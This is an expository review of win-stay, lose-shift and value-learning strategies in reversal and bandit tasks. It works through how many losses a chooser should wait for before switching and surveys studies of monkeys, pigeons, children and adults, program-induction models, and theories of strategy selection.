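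A chooser can allow for bad luck by leaving an option only after k losses in a row. With k = 1, this is strict win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS). Suppose one option pays on 80% of choices and the other on 20%, and let M(k) be the average number of trials spent at an option before leaving it. To reach k losses in a row, the chooser must first reach k − 1, which takes M(k − 1) trials on average. With probability q, the next trial is also a loss and the chooser leaves. Otherwise the count starts again from zero. This gives

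M(k) = (M(k − 1) + 1) / q, with M(0) = 0.

| k | Average stay on the good option (q = 0.2) | Average stay on the bad option (q = 0.8) | Share of choices of the good option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 trials | 1.25 trials | 80% |
| 2 | 30 trials | 2.8 trials | 91% |
| 3 | 155 trials | 4.8 trials | 97% |

A chooser that waits for one more loss before switching stays at least five times as long on the good option, but less than two trials longer on the bad one. Waiting therefore earns more reward if the good and bad options never swap.

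Patience works less well when reversals occur, because a patient chooser is slow to leave an option that has just become the worse one. The next table shows the long-run share of choices that go to the currently better option, assuming that the options swap with the same probability after every trial.

| Average trials between reversals | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | Best of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
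| No reversals | 80.0% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 99.1% | 4 |
| 200 | 79.7% | 90.5% | 95.0% | 95.9% | 4 |
| 50 | 78.8% | 87.7% | 89.7% | 87.9% | 3 |
| 20 | 77.0% | 82.6% | 81.1% | 76.7% | 2 |
| 10 | 74.0% | 75.4% | 71.0% | 65.9% | 2 |
| 5 | 68.0% | 64.6% | 59.6% | 56.1% | 1 |

With these odds, WSLS is the best of the four rules only when the options swap more often than about every eight trials. At one swap per 50 trials, as in the mouse reversal task, the best rule is to switch after three losses. An ideal chooser would also switch after three losses there if they followed a long run of rewards. However, waiting for two or four losses instead lowers the share of good choices by only about two percentage points, so an animal would need a lot of experience to discover that three is best.

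If the better option is always rewarded and the other never is, however, WSLS is best even when reversals are rare. A chooser then never leaves the better option by mistake, and each extra loss it waits for before switching adds one error per reversal.

These calculations show how much evidence a chooser should require before switching, but not how it should store that evidence. A value learner can also require more evidence by lowering its learning rate.

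### When one loss is enough

Animals can learn to rely on the outcome of a single trial. In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow gave monkeys 344 problems, each with a new pair of objects, one of which hid food. The first choice was a guess, but its outcome showed which object was right, so a monkey following WSLS would make no errors from the second trial on. Medin (1972), in *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys*, reports that the monkeys chose correctly on 52% of second trials in the first eight problems and on more than 90% in the last 112. Harlow called this improvement a *learning set*.

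A value learner with a fixed learning rate would not improve in this way, because it starts every problem with no experience of the new objects. Something more general than the objects' values must have changed, perhaps a rule or the weight that the monkeys gave to the latest outcome. Medin favoured a third explanation, that the monkeys' expectations of reward carried over from one problem to the next without any abstract rule.

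The response to losses changed most. According to Medin, early in such training, monkeys do better after a rewarded first choice than after an unrewarded one, but later the reverse is true. Harlow attributed some of the errors that followed rewards to a tendency to explore the other object.

Animals that chose like WSLS players could still remember more than the last trial. In one experiment that Medin reviews, four monkeys learned 72 pairs of objects and still chose correctly about 90% of the time one to seven months later. They could have used this longer memory in other tasks.

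Training also affects whether animals apply the rule to new problems. Chimpanzees trained on repeated reversals between just two objects chose efficiently on the second trial as soon as they met new objects, but monkeys that practised two problems for 840 trials did not. Five other monkeys did well on new objects after training with every combination of four objects, in which the same object was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Practice in which an object's past value becomes misleading may therefore help animals learn to rely on the latest outcome, though these groups were small and differed in other ways.

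In a *midsession reversal*, one option is always rewarded and the other never is, and they swap once per session. WSLS makes only one error, at the swap. Pigeons seem to use elapsed time or the number of trials, which neither WSLS nor an ordinary delta rule takes into account. Ten pigeons had 50 sessions of 80 trials, with the swap always after trial 40. They began switching too early and finished too late, and were right on about 91% of trials. When the swap instead came after 10, 25, 40, 55 or 70 trials, another group of pigeons still behaved partly as if it came near the middle. In sessions with the latest swaps, they chose wrongly on about half of the last five trials before the swap.

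Students given similar tasks used whichever rule worked. When the swap was unpredictable, they typically made one error and then changed sides. When the swap always came after trial 12 of 24, some learned to count, although they were asked not to. In one group of 18, the share whose choices around the swap fitted counting rose to 33% by the tenth session, while the share that fitted WSLS fell from 72% to 44%. These students had a good reason to give up WSLS, because counting avoids the one error that WSLS makes at the swap.

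### People and macaques with the same odds

*Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (Sang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared 32 people with three macaques in a reversal task where one option always gave a reward and the other never did.

| | People | Macaques |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals handled as WSLS would | 98.0% | 88.7% |
| Shifts after a loss | 96.2% | 70.7% |
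| Most common best model | WSLS | Value learning |
| Estimated frequency of that model | 64% | 75% |

People usually made only one error after a reversal, while the macaques often took several trials to change. But an estimated third or so of people were better described by models other than win-stay, lose-shift.

In a second task, the options gave a reward on 75% and 25% of choices. Sang and colleagues simulated rules that switch after one, two, three or four losses in a row, and found that switching after two earned the most reward. This rule would have chosen the better option on 73.9% of trials, and 37 people chose it on 71.6%. The people did slightly worse than the rule just before a reversal but better on the third trial after one. The value-learning model that had fitted the macaques in the easier task fitted these people's choices best.

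Sang and colleagues conclude that people adapt their strategy to how informative the feedback is, whereas macaques learn gradually even when one loss is decisive. The behaviour supports this, but a single process could explain it in people. Value learning with a learning rate of 1 and opposite updating is the same as WSLS, so people may have learned faster when outcomes were certain. Three macaques are also too few to represent a species, and Harlow's monkeys show how much training can change performance.

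The researchers suggested, based on brain scans, that the macaques had the information they needed but did not use it. A computer could identify the best next choice from activity related to prediction errors 86.3% of the time, compared with 62.7% by chance. At most points in the three trials before and after a reversal, its predictions were more accurate than the monkeys' own choices. However, the best choice in this task depends only on the last choice and its outcome, so if the activity reflected both, the computer could work out the best choice even if the monkey's brain never did.

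### The same people in two environments

Ferguson, Fyshe and colleagues (2023), in *Humans Adopt Different Exploration Strategies Depending on the Environment*, tested the same 30 people on two tasks, which removes differences between groups. The payoffs drifted in one task and stayed the same in the other. The "random exploration" model in the table is a value learner that chooses by softmax.

| | Drifting payoffs | Stable payoffs |
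|---|---|---|
| Options | 4 | 2 |
| Outcomes | 1 to 100 points | Win or loss |
| Trials | 400 | 5 blocks of 20, with new options in each |
| Information given beforehand | Payoffs will change slowly | One option wins 60% of the time, the other 10% |
| Positions on the screen | Fixed | Could change on every trial |
| People best described by WSLS | 20 | 0 |
| People best described by random exploration | 4 | 20 |
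| People best described by other models | 6 | 10 |

The evidence that people did not follow WSLS in the stable task is convincing. Strict WSLS would choose the better option on 0.9 / (0.4 + 0.9) = 69% of trials in the long run, and noise could only lower that figure. People chose it on 81% of trials, so they must have used more than the last outcome or learned to ignore some losses.

The success of WSLS in the drifting task is less certain. Its two parameters can capture a tendency to repeat choices, but none of the value models had a perseveration term to do the same. The researchers also counted 50 points or more as a win, so their version of WSLS had the long-run average payoff built in.

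Even if people did change their strategy, the table shows several possible reasons besides drift. Ferguson and colleagues point to the number of options, the advance information and the changing positions. Task order is another possible reason, because everyone did the drifting task first.

How much a single outcome revealed about an option may matter more than whether payoffs changed. In the drifting task, a reward was usually within a few points of the option's current average, so the latest outcome was a very good estimate of that average. In the stable task, even the better option failed 40% of the time. Testing a drifting task with only wins and losses, and a stable task with precise point payoffs, would separate the two explanations.

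When a single model had to describe each person in both tasks, a softmax value learner fitted 22 people best, and a version with a bonus for exploring uncertain options fitted the other eight best. This is consistent with the first result, because the joint fit did not allow anyone to change strategy between tasks. It shows that a value model is the better choice for predicting behaviour in both environments with one model. Some habits carried over, since people who explored more in one task tended to explore more in the other (a correlation of 0.44).

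### What children learn to ignore

*Hippocampus and striatum show distinct contributions to longitudinal changes in value-based learning* followed about 140 children, tested at age 6 or 7 and again two years later. The children learned which of two lollipops went with each of four pictures. The right choice for each picture never changed and brought a good outcome 87.5% of the time, so a loss after a right choice was misleading.

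| | Age 6 to 7 | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 70% | 80% |
| Stays after a win | 81% | 88% |
| Shifts after a loss | 47% to 50% | 42% |

With age, the children made more use of wins and shifted less after losses, which suits a task with no reversals. A value learner described them better than WSLS, assigning a typical probability of 0.64 to each of their choices, against 0.56 for WSLS. The comparison was unfair to WSLS because one parameter controlled both halves of the rule, while the children clearly treated wins and losses differently. A model with only the win-stay half reached 0.61.

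The children whom WSLS fitted better than value learning did were more often poor learners, meaning they chose correctly on fewer than half of their last 20 trials. They may have been following a rule that did not suit the task, or choosing almost at random, which a noisy rule can describe as well as a value learner can.

### Simple programs that earn rewards

In these experiments, people and animals often came closer to the rule that suited the task. To predict which rule suits a task, Carlos Correa, Thomas Griffiths and Nathaniel Daw searched for strategies that balance reward against simplicity. Each strategy in *Program-Based Strategy Induction for Reinforcement Learning* is a short computer program with two main parts. One part updates a memory of four numbers after each outcome, and the other uses those numbers to make the next choice. The programs combine basic operations, such as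 adding, comparing two numbers or picking the option with the highest total.

Each program then has a probability:

P(program) ∝ exp(β × value) × prior.

A program's value is the average reward it earns. Its prior is its probability before considering any rewards, and is lower for longer programs. Here β is the weight on reward relative to simplicity, not the inverse temperature of a softmax.

Suppose a simple program earns 11 rewards and has a prior of one in a thousand, while a more complex one earns 12 and has a prior of one in a million. With β = 1, the simple program is about 370 times as probable as the complex one. With β = 10, the complex program is 22 times as probable. They are equally probable when β is about 6.9.

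The search makes random edits to a program and tends to keep those that increase the program's probability. For a 20-trial bandit task with fixed odds, WSLS was among the simple solutions, but an *accumulator* was much more effective. It adds a point to an option's total after each win on that option or loss on the other, and always picks the option with the higher total. Most of the programs that beat it were small variations on it.

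Programs that count only some outcomes lay between these. Counting only losses can produce WSLS. A chooser that always picks the option with fewer losses, and picks A when the two are tied, stays at A until the first loss, then moves to B. A loss at B ties the totals, so it returns to A. This chooser keeps a growing record of losses but behaves exactly like a strict WSLS player.

Counting only rewards creates a different problem, because a strict chooser would never leave the first option that rewarded it. No loss could lower that option's total. Adding noise to the choices solves this, and the noisy version earned slightly more than WSLS. The researchers relate this version to evidence that rodents and people sometimes learn more from good outcomes than from bad ones.

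Accumulators also produced a pattern seen in the Horizon Task, where people's choices become more predictable as a game goes on. An accumulator's totals grow with each reward, so the gap between the options tends to widen and a softmax with a fixed temperature becomes less random, without any separate instruction to explore less.

### A program for drifting rewards

An accumulator does poorly when reward chances drift, because old outcomes never fade from its totals. For the three-option drifting task that Ebitz and colleagues gave to monkeys, the search found rules that switch between distinct states instead of adding up outcomes. A simple one stays after a win and picks at random after a loss, which closely resembles the explore and exploit states previously used to describe the monkeys' choices.

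After a loss at a new option, a more elaborate program tries another at random. Once an option has produced a win, the program leaves it only after three losses in a row. It counts consecutive losses in one of its memory slots and resets the count after each win.

This combines two values of k from the earlier calculation. One loss is enough to reject an option with no record of success, but three are needed to reject one that has produced a reward. The threshold model of foraging produces a similar pattern, but it changes its estimates gradually. To distinguish the two, a choice record would have to show whether the chance of leaving rises sharply at the third loss or a little with each loss. The researchers compared their programs with the monkeys only in broad terms and did not fit the programs to the monkeys' choices.

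The method shows which programs are worth having but doesn't explain how an animal would find them. Each run of the search took 500,000 steps and estimated a program's value from thousands of simulated games, far more experience than any animal could have. *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (2026) describes how people learn sequences as a related kind of search, in which resources are limited and the result depends on the route taken.

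Another weakness is the measure of simplicity, which penalises long programs but not programs that need a lot of memory or time to run. It also depends on which basic operations the researchers provide. If the list of operations included the delta rule, value learning would become simpler and more probable without any change in the task. To predict behaviour in a new task, a researcher would have to fix both the list and the value of β in advance.

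### Learning, calculating or inheriting a rule

Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto proposed in 2006 that people learn which strategy to use from the rewards each one earns. In their theory, each strategy has an expectation that increases with those rewards, and people choose strategies in proportion to these expectations. If WSLS has an expectation of 60 and a more patient rule has one of 10, a person would use WSLS on 60 / 70 = 86% of occasions. The theory implies that people are slower to change strategies after a longer history of success. If WSLS stopped earning anything, the patient rule would need 50 points of reward to draw level, compared with only 5 after a shorter history that left the expectations at 6 and 1.

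This theory applies value learning to strategies instead of options. Someone could follow a strict switching rule on every trial and still have chosen that rule by learning its value. So even if WSLS fits individual choices better, that would not rule out value learning about strategies.

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths argue that people also predict how well a strategy will work on the problem in front of them. A strategy's worth is approximately

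expected reward − cost of the time it takes.

People learn to predict both the reward a rule will bring and the time it will take from features of the problem. In the 80/20 task with a reversal every 50 trials, WSLS brings 0.67 rewards per trial, and waiting for three losses before switching brings 0.74. Suppose WSLS takes half a second per choice and the three-loss rule, which requires counting, takes 1.5 seconds. If each second subtracts 0.02 rewards, the three-loss rule is better, with a net 0.71 rewards per trial against 0.66 for WSLS. If each second subtracts 0.1, WSLS is better, with 0.62 against 0.59. Time pressure should therefore make people use simpler rules, even if the rewards stay the same.

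John McNamara, Alasdair Houston and colleagues instead argue that natural selection favours rules that work well on average in the environments a species usually meets. An animal may therefore behave poorly in a laboratory task where the patterns its ancestors relied on do not hold. An evolved rule can still be flexible if past conditions changed often enough for flexibility to be useful.

The four proposals make different predictions about what happens when the environment changes.

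| Proposal | Change without warning | Change marked by a familiar signal |
|---|---|---|
| Search for simple programs | A different program becomes best; no prediction about speed | The same, unless the program can use the signal |
| Learning which strategy pays | Gradual change, slower after long success | Still gradual |
| Predicting reward and time cost | Change as predictions improve | Immediate change if the signal predicts which strategy is better |
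| Evolved rules | The inherited rule persists, including any flexibility it has | Change only if the rule responds to such signals |

### Which predictions researchers have tested

Lieder and Griffiths have tested the difference between learning and predicting most directly. *When to use which heuristic* (2015) compared their prediction account with two models in which people learn which strategy to use, one of them Rieskamp and Otto's. All three could explain how people adapt when every problem is of the same type. Only the prediction account could also explain how people adapt to a mixture of types and change strategy from one decision to the next. *Strategy selection as rational metareasoning* (2017) reported four further experiments that confirmed the theory's distinctive predictions. These studies covered areas from decision-making to arithmetic, so they support the general theory more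 than any claim about WSLS.

People may judge strategies on the spot as well as learn about them from experience. *Strategy selection in complex tasks through adaptive integration*, by Mills, Gershman and Tenenbaum, used a video game in which players crossed a grid of moving coloured tiles while obeying complicated rules about the order of colours. Players soon found shortcuts, such as stepping only on red tiles, and changed them when the game began to favour others. A model that combined past learning with a limited amount of fresh evaluation described players' behaviour best. The study provides evidence about how people adapt to change, but not about which memory they use in a bandit task.

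Differences between species give some support to the idea that these rules evolved. Pigeons, pigs and cattle tend to return to a choice that has just paid off, while rats, Siamese fighting fish and honeybees tend to shift. Staying suits food that lasts, and shifting suits food that runs out. Training also seems to barely change pigeons' tendency to rely on time in the midsession task. But a theory that can explain either staying or shifting after the fact is hard to disprove. A stronger test would be to measure how food is distributed in the habitats of closely related species and, before testing any of them, predict which ones shift.

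No inherited rule can be completely fixed, at least in primates. Harlow's monkeys needed hundreds of problems to reach their best performance, and the macaques playing against a computer largely gave up win-stay, lose-shift once the computer exploited it. Both results are consistent with the animals learning which strategy earns more reward, but also with their learning how much weight to give the latest outcome, without choosing between separate strategies.

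A reversal task could test whether people select among rules. On a red background, one option would be rewarded on 100% of choices and the other on 0%. On a blue background, the rates would be 80% and 20%. In both, the options would swap rates about every 50 trials. People would practise until they switched options after one loss on red and three on blue. If they then changed rules as soon as the colour changed, that would favour the idea that they predict which rule will work over the idea that they slowly learn which one earns more reward.

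This behaviour would not yet show that people have two rules, because someone who knows the odds and infers which option is currently better would behave the same way. The experimenter could therefore add a purple background and tell people that it means reward odds of 90% and 10% for the two options. After a long run of rewards, someone who makes ideal inferences from those odds would switch after two losses. Someone with only the two practised rules would switch after one loss on some occasions and three on others. Their average could still be two, so the experimenter would have to examine each reversal separately.
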